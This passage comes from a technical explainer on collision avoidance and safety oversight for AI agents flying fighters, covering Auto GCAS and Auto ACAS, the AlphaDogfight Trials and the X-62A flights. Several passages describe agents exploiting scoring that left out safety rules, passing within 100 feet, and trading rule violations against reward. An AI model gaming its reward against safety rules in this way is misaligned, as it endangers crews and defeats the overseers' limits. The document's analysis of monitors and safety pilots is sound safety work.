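t = −(r · v) / |v|²

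d = |r + vt|

Here t is the time until the aircraft are closest and d is their distance apart at that moment. Suppose the opponent is 6,000 feet ahead and 300 feet to one side, and the closing speed is 900 knots. If both aircraft fly straight, they will pass 300 feet apart in just under four seconds, which breaks the rule. But neither is likely to fly straight. In four seconds, an opponent pulling 5 g could move more than 1,200 feet to either side, so the aircraft might collide or might miss by 1,500 feet.

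The software could assume the worst about the opponent, as the manual requires of pilots. Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost every head-on pass, because the opponent could always turn into the AI's aircraft at the last moment. Human pilots accept close passes because they expect the other pilot to follow the same conventions and to want to survive. To be useful in a dogfight, an AI agent needs a similar expectation, which engineers can write by hand or the agent can learn from practice. A learned expectation is hard to check. Valpiani said in the video that parts of machine learning are "not fully understandable", and that no civil or military process exists to certify such agents for flight-critical systems.

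Training can also teach an agent to break a rule when the expected reward outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose developers give an agent 1 point for a gun shot and take away 100 for entering the bubble. An agent that maximizes its expected score will then take any shot that it estimates has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a violation. Over thousands of fights, that could mean many violations. Developers can also leave out a rule, as in the ACE simulations, which at first had none against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added one before the real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

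The Navy's "established trend" is also awkward for software. Software can measure whether the opponent is drifting left or right across the nose, but the drift is close to zero when two aircraft are on a collision course, so a small sensor error could reverse the result. Engineers could make the agent keep to the first side it picks. This would stop it switching back and forth, but the human pilot might still have picked the side that leads to a collision.

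For an AI agent, the rough equivalent of losing sight is losing current data on the opponent's position, which comes from a sensor or a radio link. The agent can turn away when the latest position is too old, and it would probably detect a lost signal more reliably than a busy student notices a lost aircraft. The time limit would have to be very short, since the gap in the head-on example shrinks by 760 feet in half a second. A mistake like the Kansas instructor's would be harder to catch, because if the data arrive on time but indicate the wrong turn, the software has no basis for rejecting them unless a second source disagrees.

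The rules that call for judgement are the hardest to code. The condition "a dangerous situation is developing" has no threshold, and under the manual, compliance "does not preclude sound aircrew judgement" in situations the manual does not clearly define. Pilots call a stop with a spoken phrase or by rocking their wings. The simplest arrangement is for the safety pilot to hear or see the call and disconnect the agent, but this adds a human reaction time to every stop.

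Designers also have to decide whether to put the rules in the agent or in separate software. The 500-foot bubble is a training rule, and according to the U.S. Navy text, a pilot who keeps that distance in a real head-on pass may fly straight into the opponent's weapons. This is a reason to put the rule in separate software, which engineers can change without retraining the agent. But an agent that has never learned the rule would keep steering closer than 500 feet, and the software would have to keep overriding it.

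## Automatic collision avoidance on crewed fighters, 1990s to 2020s

Engineers developed software that could override a fighter pilot long before AI agents flew fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) turns it away from another aircraft. Both take control without the pilot's approval. Singletary and colleagues describe such systems as supervisors that use run time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system monitors a controller and overrides it when it becomes unsafe. The principle is the same whether the controller is a person or a neural network. But only the ground system has entered regular service, and in a dogfight the other aircraft is often the more immediate danger.

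### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

*A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions* (Swihart, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) describes a first version that flew on an F-16 in 1991 and 1992, for low-level attacks at night. Its computer held a digital terrain map and located the aircraft on it using the aircraft's navigation system and radar altimeter. The present system uses GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA.

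The computer first simplifies the terrain by scanning an area around the predicted flight path, sorting the terrain heights by distance and keeping only the highest point at each distance (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*). The result is a kind of silhouette that the computer can quickly compare with a flight path. This method is cautious because it treats a peak near the edge of the scanned area as if it were straight ahead.

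The computer also continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. On this path, the aircraft carries on as before for a short time, then rolls to wings level, pulls 5 g and climbs. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, the stores under its wings and the thrust available.

The system activates when the recovery path touches the terrain silhouette. A pilot can dive straight at a mountain without setting it off, as long as a pull-up would still clear the mountain. When the system activates, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command. It then returns control to the pilot. In the early version, two chevrons on the head-up display moved together as activation approached and met in an X, and a recorded voice announced both the automatic pull-up and the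 return of control. The pilot can override the system at any time.

Skoog's team measured the danger of each test run in seconds instead of feet. "Available reaction time" was how long a crew could delay the recovery and still miss the ground, and so how long they would have to save themselves if the automatic system failed. The first runs allowed at least four seconds, and the team worked down through three and two to a minimum of 1.5. The same margin in feet would have given crews more time in some dives than in others. At 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 1,000 feet in 1.5 seconds in a vertical dive, but only about 180 feet in a 10-degree dive.

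The research flights ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months. The F-35 followed in 2019.

### The save record

The highest published count is from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. That count did not change between 2024 and August 2026. The government's figure, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. It is probably lower only because it is older, since AFRL has raised its count before, from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

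One of the 13 was a student who lost consciousness under g while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The F-16 was heading for the ground when the system rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder. Cases like this are strong evidence that the system saves pilots, because an unconscious pilot could hardly have recovered alone. But AFRL and Lockheed Martin both have an interest in the count, and it covers only successes, leaving out any cases where the system acted without need or failed to act. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

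The US Navy has been slower to adopt such systems. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes a similar system that the Navy planned to introduce on older F/A-18s in early 2026. Sixteen of its test flights were for checking that it did not activate when it shouldn't. The Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS itself on newer F/A-18s, according to Aviation Week.

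### Why the systems act so late

Designers of both systems worked to the same three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) explains that preventing collisions comes last because partial protection that pilots accept is better than complete protection that they reject. A nuisance activation, in which the system intervenes without any real danger, spoils a training run and gives the pilot a reason to switch the system off. Researchers have since surveyed F-16 pilots about how much they trust Auto GCAS.

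Under Skoog's version of the first requirement, the system may manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is reasonably certain not to make things worse. If the data are doubtful, the system should therefore leave the pilot in control, even though it will sometimes fail to prevent a collision as a result.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between preventing collisions and interrupting legitimate passes. Suppose a computer predicts how far apart two fighters will pass, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 150 feet. Of 1,001 passes, 1,000 are at exactly the permitted 500 feet and one is on a true collision course. If the system takes over whenever the predicted distance is under 200 feet, it has an 82 percent chance of catching the collision and interrupts about 23 legitimate passes. Widening the trigger to 400 feet raises the chance to 99 percent but interrupts about 250 legitimate passes.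 A pilot might reasonably conclude that the system with the wider trigger was broken, since it would almost always take over when there was no collision to prevent.

Waiting solves this problem because the prediction improves as the aircraft get closer and either pilot has less time to change course. If the typical error falls to 50 feet, the 200-foot trigger responds to almost every collision course and interrupts almost no legitimate passes. But waiting also leaves the aircraft less room to turn, so designers set the system to act when an aggressive manoeuvre is only just enough to prevent a collision.

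Turner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the training rules. Pilots may legitimately pass 500 feet apart, so a system that always kept aircraft at least that far apart would have to intervene in passes that the pilots had under control. Auto ACAS therefore has to act late enough that the aircraft end up less than 500 feet apart, but early enough to prevent a collision. This means it cannot enforce the 500-foot rule, because the aircraft will normally have broken the rule by the time the system has prevented a collision.

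### How Auto ACAS chooses an escape

Work on Auto ACAS began after the Air Force asked how uncrewed aircraft could share airspace with each other and with crewed aircraft. At about the same time, its safety centre asked for a system like Auto GCAS to prevent mid-air collisions between fighters. The warning system on airliners was unsuitable because it works at distances of 20 to 40 miles and would give warnings whenever fighters flew in formation. The United States and Sweden ran a concept study from May 2000 to March 2001 and then built a system together.

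Swihart and colleagues expected avoiding other aircraft to be much harder than avoiding the ground, partly because the ground is large and stationary, whereas another aircraft moves and its pilot's next actions are uncertain. In their system, each aircraft's computer calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the computer took over and flew a fixed escape manoeuvre. It can predict this path quite accurately, even though it can't know where the pilot will fly in the next few seconds. The aircraft then "claims" the space around its escape path, allowing for its wingspan, navigation error and prediction error, and sends the claim to the other aircraft by datalink, a radio connection between their computers.

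The first version had two escape maneuvers, a 5 g pull and a roll followed by a 5 g pull. The later version that Turner and colleagues describe has nine. In seven of them, the aircraft changes its bank angle by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, to either side, and then pulls 5 g. The eighth is a gentle push of −0.5 g. In the ninth, the aircraft continues the turn it was already making, which can be best if the pilot has already started to dodge.

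Each aircraft considers three of the nine escapes at a time, the best one so far and two alternatives. If two aircraft are nearly head-on, the software drops every escape to the left so that both turn right, which matches the American training rule for a head-on pass. For each of the three, the computer predicts the next 4.5 seconds of flight. The datalink can't carry the whole path, so the computer sends four points along the path and the velocities at the start and end, and the other aircraft's computer fills in a smooth curve.

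If each aircraft has three candidate escapes, two aircraft have nine combinations and four have 81. Each computer calculates how close the aircraft would come under every combination and picks the one that best keeps them apart. If two aircraft would pass 250 feet apart if both turned right, but only 30 feet apart if one turned right and the other left, both computers should choose the two right turns, since they are working from the same data.

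The data arrive with a slight delay and some messages get lost. If each computer changed its choice at every calculation, one aircraft might respond to a plan that the other had just dropped. The designers therefore let the computers change their choices only at intervals, although the computers update the predicted paths continuously.

The uncertainty around each escape path grows with time, so the space each aircraft claims is shaped like a cone. When the two cones just touch, in both space and time, each aircraft begins its escape. If the cones overlap deeply, the software does nothing, because this could mean that the two computers have chosen a bad combination. An escape ends when the aircraft are moving apart, or after 4.5 seconds at the latest. Most last two or three seconds.

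A collision avoidance system can wait longer before acting if it moves both aircraft. In the example of two fighters closing at 900 knots, one aircraft in a level 5 g turn needs about 2.5 seconds, not counting the time to roll, to open a gap of 500 feet. If both turn away, they need about 1.8 seconds. For a gap of 200 feet, the times are about 1.6 and 1.1 seconds. During the extra 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, it may become clear that no escape is needed.

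### The 2003 flight tests

The first flights used a virtual target, a computer on the ground that sent datalink messages imitating a nearby aircraft. Later flights used two real F-16s, one of them the VISTA, which could also imitate an uncrewed aircraft. On August 7, 2003, the two flew at each other repeatedly, and the system separated them every time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*.

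Results across the whole series were more mixed. Flight International's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reported that 343 of 586 attempted runs, made over 32 flights, were successful. The success rate was 59 percent against a virtual aircraft and 38 percent with two real ones. If these figures cover the same runs, the totals imply that fewer than about 30 runs involved two real aircraft.

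The test team said that the system always prevented a collision, even in unsuccessful runs, but mostly with about 100 feet to spare when they wanted at least 200. However, the pilots always kept an offset of at least 200 feet, so the aircraft might well have missed each other anyway. The runs are therefore better evidence of whether the system acted at the right time and in the right direction than of whether it prevented collisions, and on timing and direction it was promising but unreliable. Turner and colleagues later listed its problems, including datalink failures, escape maneuvers that pilots didn't always find acceptable, and trouble when the geometry changed quickly, which is serious for a system meant for dogfights.

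The system also sometimes returned control to the pilot when the aircraft was upside down or its nose was 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon. The test team recommended that an operational version recover to a safer position before returning control. This would be harder with an AI agent, because the designers would also have to decide whether to return control to the agent or the safety pilot.

### Auto ICAS and the missing datalink

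The nine-escape version flew on the VISTA and another F-16 in a Test Pilot School project called Have Posit II. Each aircraft carried the software in a training pod. Edwards Air Force Base's *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* lists planned encounters that should trigger an escape, as well as formation flying, rejoins and aggressive manoeuvres like those in combat training. Warrior Maven's *Air Force Averts Supersonic Mid-Air Crashes* later reported 19 test flights with two aircraft and one with three.

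A turn away from another aircraft can point a fighter at the ground, so AFRL and Lockheed Martin combined the ground and air collision avoidance systems into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). In an Aviation Week article reposted as Grams Luftfartsblogg's *AW vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016), Lockheed Martin's programme manager explained that avoiding the ground has priority, and that the air-to-air part accounts for terrain so that it never commands an escape that would then require a fly-up. After a student project in September 2015, a test squadron at Edwards began flying the system in May 2016 and completed 17 flights by early August. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Completes Integrated Collision Avoidance Tests* describes one demonstration from the cockpit, in which two F-16s approached each other head-on in a mountain valley and the system pulled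 the reporter's aircraft up.

AFRL considers the flight tests, which it dates to 2017, a success and the software ready for service. Its account gives no success rate to compare with the 2003 figures, so it is hard to tell how much the system improved. The system did not enter service because the datalink used in the tests was unsuitable for operations, and AFRL has said that no available link had the necessary speed and encryption.

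AFRL was also developing the system for the F-35 in a joint programme with Britain, and expected the same difficulty there. The latest public report seems to be The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (July 2025). The automatic system was still in development then and needed position updates at least 20 times a second, ideally 40. A related system, which helps F-35 pilots steer clear of airliners manually, was in flight test, but the F-35 programme had deferred it from the aircraft's next major upgrade. No air force was publicly known to have put Auto ICAS into regular service by late 2026.

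The delay leaves aircraft and pilots at risk. AFRL said mid-air collisions destroyed an average of one F-16 a year, though the most recent loss it mentioned was in 2016. It also cited a Pentagon projection that Auto ICAS would save 18 F-16s and F-35s and eight pilots by 2040.

### Where Auto ACAS is weakest

An aircraft without the system is harder to avoid. Lockheed Martin (2003) noted that the equipped fighter must then detect the other aircraft with its own sensor, such as radar. A fighter's radar looks mainly forward, so it may not detect an aircraft approaching from the side or behind. The other aircraft also sends no escape path, so the software has to predict where it will go. The software assumes a straight line if it has only the other aircraft's velocity, and a continued turn if that aircraft is turning hard. Turner and colleagues add extra uncertainty to these predictions because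 the other pilot's intentions are unknown. The system also needs to act earlier because only one of the two aircraft will dodge, even though its prediction is less accurate.

Bad position data cause a different kind of failure. With 20 updates a second, two aircraft closing at 900 knots get 76 feet closer between updates. The software can bridge a short gap by projecting the last known path forward, but it discards data that are too old, so an aircraft whose signal drops out may disappear from the calculation. If the signal comes back when the cones already overlap, the rule against acting on overlapping cones would presumably prevent the escape the pilots need.

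Wrong data that arrive on time may be worse than missing data. The software uses the datalink rather than radar when both seem to show the same aircraft. A large error would probably make the two positions differ so much that the software treated them as separate aircraft, and the radar track could still trigger an escape. An error of 100 or 200 feet might go unnoticed, and that is as large as the entire margin in many of the successful 2003 runs. The flight control system's gyroscopes can replace an aircraft's own failed navigation unit for the few seconds an escape lasts, as Swihart and colleagues describe, but a position reported by another aircraft is harder to check.

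In a dogfight, safe and dangerous flying are hard to tell apart until very late. Kevin Price, who manages the work at AFRL, told Aviation Week that fighters can manoeuvre extremely aggressively within 500 feet of each other and the system will not engage unless they are going to collide. If so, it has overcome the main weakness of the 2003 version, but the claim comes from the programme's manager, without published figures. To allow close formation flying, the software also switches off automatic escape manoeuvres when another aircraft is near and closing slowly. A pursuer that approached its opponent slowly from behind might therefore lose the protection just before colliding.

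Because of these uncertainties, engineers built a test mode in which the software records when it would have acted but cannot move the controls. Pilots can then fly ordinary practice fights without interruption and count afterwards how many nuisance activations there would have been. The Have Raider project planned to use the VISTA's system in this way. A team flying an AI agent also has to choose between an active system, which might interrupt the fight unnecessarily, and one that only records, which gives no protection.

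Even if Auto ACAS were active, a safety pilot could not rely on it much. It acts only once it is too late for a pilot to react, so a safety pilot who waits to see whether it works has no time left if it doesn't. To provide a second layer of protection, the pilot has to disconnect the agent earlier, when the pass may still look legitimate, and has only a few seconds to do so in a head-on pass.

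## From simulated dogfights to the first AI-controlled flights, 2020 to 2022

Before any AI agent flew a real fighter, DARPA had agents fight each other in simulated F-16s. Eight teams, ranging from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin, entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which began in 2019 and ended with an online final on August 18–20, 2020. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

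Heron's agent learned to fight by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. It practised against 102 other agents in billions of simulated fights, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final. Its human opponent, known only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Banger flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, and felt none of the g-forces the same manoeuvres would cause in a real aircraft.

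The rules of the fights were simple. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent, explain that two aircraft fought for up to five minutes. Fifty times per simulated second, an agent could read the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and move its own controls. Nobody fired a gun. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone, reaching 1 degree to each side of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. With d as the distance in feet, the damage per second was:

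D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate rose from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, then fell to zero at closer range. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or went below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues do not list collision as a way of losing.

### How the scoring rewarded head-on attacks

This formula encouraged an agent to fly straight at its opponent. In a head-on pass, more than a third of the possible damage came when the aircraft were between 1,000 and 500 feet apart. At 1,000 feet the cone is about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16, so an aircraft doing damage at that range is pointing almost exactly at the other one.

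The scoring also conflicted with the 500-foot training rule. At a closing speed of 900 knots, an agent making a 5 g turn would have to turn away about 3,800 feet out to obey the rule, before it was close enough to do any damage. An agent willing to pass within 100 feet could keep aiming until it was about 1,700 feet away.

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at once and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. DeMay and colleagues attribute the agent's 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin's agent in the final largely to accurate forward gun attacks, and describe its wins over Banger as "quick kills at the merge". Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but the agent won that one too.

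Lockheed Martin's agent also learned to attack head-on, and its reward functions help to explain why. The agent combined three specialized networks with a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. Developers rewarded one of the three for getting behind its opponent and penalized it for getting too close from behind, so that it wouldn't overshoot. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent from any direction and didn't penalize them for closeness. Pope and colleagues write that these two learned to attack "from all sides, including head on". The combined agent also beat a weapons school graduate 5–0, partly with aggressive head-on shots. Because two teams arrived at this tactic separately, the shared scoring is a better explanation than a quirk of Heron's training.

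The agents handled the ground differently from other aircraft, because flying too low lost the fight while near misses carried no penalty. Pope and colleagues penalized low flying from somewhat above the 1,000-foot floor, which gave their agent a buffer. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that in earlier trials its agents had broken the floor in almost half of their defensive situations, so the team concentrated on this before the final. Banger took the last fight down to the floor to exploit the old weakness, but the agent stayed above the floor. Developers can apparently train a bad habit out of an agent when they can see from the score that it loses fights.

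Colonel Daniel Javorsek, then manager of the ACE programme, told Aviation Week that the simulation left out the 500-foot bubble and the training limit on head-on gunshots, and that both aircraft "were violating routinely". The real training rule bans head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet, three times the simulated gun's maximum range, so all the damage from such attacks would have broken the rule. Banger had spent years learning to avoid these shots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial intelligence easily beats human fighter pilot in DARPA trial* reports the pilot's view that the AI exploited habits built by the training rules.

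The 5–0 result is still good evidence that an agent can aim and manoeuvre extremely well when it knows exactly where everything is. It is poor evidence of how an agent would perform under the training rules, and no evidence that it could follow them. The lack of those rules might be an advantage in war, and Banger told Aviation Week that he would welcome an autonomous aircraft taking the head-on shot in combat. But an agent trained without them would have been a dangerous opponent for a real F-16 with people in it.

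### What had to change before an agent could fly

The simulation provided perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor can. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect and partial information among the things their simulation needed before their agent could move to real aircraft. (The X-62A's AI eventually flew 27 intercepts using data from an operational sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).)

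Even a change of computer could alter how an agent flew. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The agent made fifty decisions a second, so these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team responded by rounding the network's inputs and outputs. For a safety pilot, this means a manoeuvre that looked harmless in the simulator may happen slightly differently in the air.

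Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists simulators, small test aircraft and interfaces to full-sized fighters among the things the laboratory built for ACE. DARPA had planned a phase of small-aircraft flights but skipped it once the X-62A was available, which the programme's manager said saved a year or more. The decision was reasonable because the X-62A had a safety pilot and automatic safety trips. It also meant that the agents' first real flights were in a full-sized jet with two people on board.

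The Air Force spent more than a year and about $15 million upgrading that jet, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*. Its engineers renewed the simulation system and added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS), a Lockheed Martin computer system that can host agents from different developers. In the autumn of 2022, before any agent flew the jet, crews checked in flight that its normal flight controls still worked with the new equipment and that it could imitate a drone, a business jet and a standard F-16.

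Johns Hopkins APL supplied the last component, the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), software that connects the agents to the aircraft, the simulated weapons, the pilots and the ground team. "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A," ACE's technical lead at APL said in the lab's press release.

### The path of one command

Suppose an agent decides to pull hard towards its opponent. Published accounts each describe only part of what happens next, but together they suggest roughly this sequence:

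1. The agent passes its command to ADOM. APL put training rules and safety protocols into this software, so a bad command could meet its first limit here. Johns Hopkins APL doesn't explain whether ADOM blocks a command that would break a rule or only reports it.
2. The command goes on to SACS. The person in the front seat has already used a tablet to choose the agent, and the agent has no control until somebody pushes a button in the cockpit. A safety filter can also alter a command before it gets this far, as Singletary and colleagues later showed with a human pilot's commands.
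3. The simulation system works out how the simulated aircraft would respond. The X-62A imitates an F-16 even when an F-16 is what the testers want, because individual F-16s fly slightly differently. If the simulated F-16 has the usual limits in its flight controls, it will refuse a pull of much more than 9 g.
4. The F-16's own flight control computer receives the resulting commands and passes them to the actuators, which move the control surfaces. The safety pilot or a safety trip can cut off the agent here. The USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, which describes the aircraft before its upgrade, places both the pilot's disengagement and the automatic monitors at this computer. Under the 6.8 g limit of the time, a 7 g pull would have ended the run.

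The limits in ADOM, SACS and the simulation system are in software that changes often. For every ACE flight test since late 2022, APL has coordinated changes to the system, including the agents, the control laws and the software on the aircraft. A mistake in one of them could remove a limit without anyone noticing. Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense that the simulation system and SACS are "completely independent" of the F-16's flight control system. That independence is a good reason to rely on the cut-off at the end of the path.

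The safety trips there do not cover the distance to an opponent, so any automatic check on that distance has to happen earlier, perhaps through the training rules in ADOM. Frequent changes in ADOM make mistakes more likely. The lack of a distance trip mattered little in 2022 because the opponents were simulated.

### The flights of December 2022

AFRL states that the team carried out 12 flight tests with AI agents between December 1 and 16, 2022. Breaking Defense instead reports that the first AI flight slipped from December 1 to December 9 and that the two programmes involved had flown about 14 times by December 16. Perhaps AFRL counted tests differently and gave the dates of the whole campaign, including work on the ground. Lockheed Martin (2023) refers to a "17-plus hour flight by an AI agent", whereas Trimble writes in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that the tests took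 place over a 17-hour period. The most plausible reading is that agents flew for just over 17 hours in total, since this averages a little under an hour and a half for each of 12 flights.

Under ACE, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew practice dogfights against simulated opponents. A separate AFRL programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, flew its own agents in basic navigation and in simulated fights beyond visual range. At the time, only three people were qualified as safety pilots.

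The crew could test the agents against a simulated opponent without risking a collision with it. If an agent flew through the opponent's position, the only consequence was a bad result in the data. Hobbs and colleagues recommended the same precaution for their formation test, starting with a simulated lead aircraft before using a real one. A simulated opponent's position is known exactly unless engineers add errors on purpose, so these flights probably didn't test how the agents performed with poor information about the other aircraft.

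AFRL reports that both programmes' agents stayed within real airspace limits while manoeuvring. Engineers could swap one programme's agent for the other's in minutes. On the first day of AI flights, a completely different AI took off less than two hours after the first. Cotting said the parked aircraft can act as its own simulator, so engineers can test new software on the ground before flying it. An official from AFRL's programme said the design of the safety trips allowed the team to update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

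ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He didn't say what the differences were or how large they were, which would be useful to know because even a small difference can affect safety in some situations. A slightly slower roll than in simulation would hardly matter over an empty range, but it could use up much of the safety margin in a close pass.

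Seventeen hours is also a short time to look for rare failures. Even if nothing serious went wrong, the true rate could be as high as about one serious failure every six hours, at the 95 percent confidence level. Each version of the AI flew for much less than 17 hours, because the flights involved several agents and engineers updated some of them along the way.

### A hazard analysis for a formation test

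More flying alone would not solve this problem. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate, originally from research on self-driving cars, that conventional testing of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours. In their 2022 study, they therefore try to identify the dangers before the flight. The study covers the planned Have Leash formation test, not the ACE dogfights.

The method is called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as getting too close to another aircraft. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every signal in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous to send it, not to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to send it for too long or stop too soon. They call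 each dangerous case an "unsafe control action" and write down a likely cause and a requirement that should prevent it.

This approach is more useful for AI than asking which parts might break, because a neural network can work as built and still give a dangerous command. For example, one unsafe control action in the study is a network command that would bring the aircraft too close together. The suggested cause is training that didn't consider the safety constraints, as happened in the AlphaDogfight simulations. Hobbs and colleagues require developers to penalize unsafe behaviour during training, train the network with a run time assurance filter in place, or do both.

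Another unsafe control action is the monitor's failure to switch control to the pilot when the pilot asks for it or the aircraft exceeds a limit. The cause would be a fault in the monitor, so the study requires the system to alert the pilot to any such fault and switch to pilot control by default. This works only for faults the system can detect, because a monitor with an undetected fault would neither warn the pilot nor switch control. The study also recommends two to four redundant paths for the pilot's control signals, but these would not help much if the selector were still set to the network.

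STPA can't show that a list of dangers is complete, and the study gives no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work that other solutions might replace. The analysis is useful mainly because it makes designers examine every connection, including those that seem too simple to fail.

### The separation buffer

For collision avoidance, the study requires the straight-line distance between the two aircraft to stay above a minimum, ϱ_c. It doesn't give a value for ϱ_c, which the test team would have to choose.

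As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a wingman could be at the minimum distance and closing too fast to stop in time. The filter therefore has to act earlier when the closing speed is higher. If the wingman approaches from behind at a closing speed v and can reduce that speed at a steady rate a, it must begin slowing down at a distance of at least:

d = ϱ_c + v² / (2a)

Suppose an aircraft can reduce its closing speed by 10 feet per second every second. At a closing speed of 10 feet per second, it needs only 5 feet beyond the minimum separation, and at 100 knots it needs about 1,400 feet. In a head-on pass at 900 knots, it would need about 19 nautical miles, so slowing down won't work and the aircraft have to turn aside.

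Hobbs and colleagues add "soft" constraints, which the network should learn to respect but the filter doesn't enforce. Within 500 feet horizontally, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and fly no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can see it. Between 300 and 100 feet, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. Two aircraft in a dogfight would break these constraints constantly, which is one reason not to apply the study's conclusions to the ACE flights without changes. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) later tested a filter of this general type in simulation, on a model of the X-62A flown by a neural network, and the filter kept the simulated aircraft safe.

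### The safety pilot as the last line of defence

Hobbs and colleagues call the safety pilot in the Have Leash plan "the last line of safety". The pilot backs up both the filter and the monitor, and is solely responsible for enforcing the soft constraints.

If the leader's reported position is wrong, the network and the filter may both act on the same bad data, but the pilot can look out of the window and see where the leader is. The study therefore requires the pilot to take over or end the test after losing sight of the leader for too long. The pilot should also end the test if distracted, but this is hard to rely on because distracted pilots may not notice that they are distracted.

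The study also treats taking over too early as an unsafe control action, because it ends the test and wastes the flight. It recommends briefing the pilot on the limits of the filter and the monitor before every test. A pilot who knows these limits can confidently wait longer before taking over, which helps the test but leaves less time to react if the automatic systems fail.

In a formation test, the safety pilot usually has time to intervene. A wingman 300 feet from its leader and closing at 10 feet per second would take 30 seconds to reach it, long enough for the pilot to notice a problem, think about it and take over. In a head-on pass with a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the aircraft would cover the same distance in a fifth of a second.

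## AI against a crewed F-16 and the time left at high closing speed, 2023

In September 2023, AI agents began to fly the X-62A against a real F-16 with a human pilot, after first flights against simulated opponents. Defense News reported that the dogfights lasted two weeks and included vertical manoeuvring and nose-to-nose passes. They continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

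In DARPA's video, Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the AI defended at first, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted her as saying, "We got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour."

This order gave the human pilot the most control at the start. A pilot attacking from behind can see the AI's aircraft and decide how close to come. When the AI attacks, it makes that decision, but the two aircraft are still flying in roughly the same direction, so the gap usually shrinks slowly. In a nose-to-nose pass, the gap shrinks very quickly, and either aircraft can make the pass dangerous by turning the wrong way.

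### Speed, distance and number of flights

Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the speed as Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. Defense News and the Air Force gave 1,200 miles per hour, which is closer to Mach 1.7 at the heights where fighters usually practise. Neither is a believable speed for a single aircraft in a dogfight. At 1,200 miles per hour, a level 5 g turn would take an aircraft around a circle more than seven miles across, so the opponents would soon lose sight of each other.

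The number makes sense as a closing speed, with each aircraft flying at about 600 miles per hour. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports that the X-62A flew at a little over 550 miles per hour on Kendall's flight in May 2024, which supports this reading. Mach 2 is probably a loose conversion of the same number.

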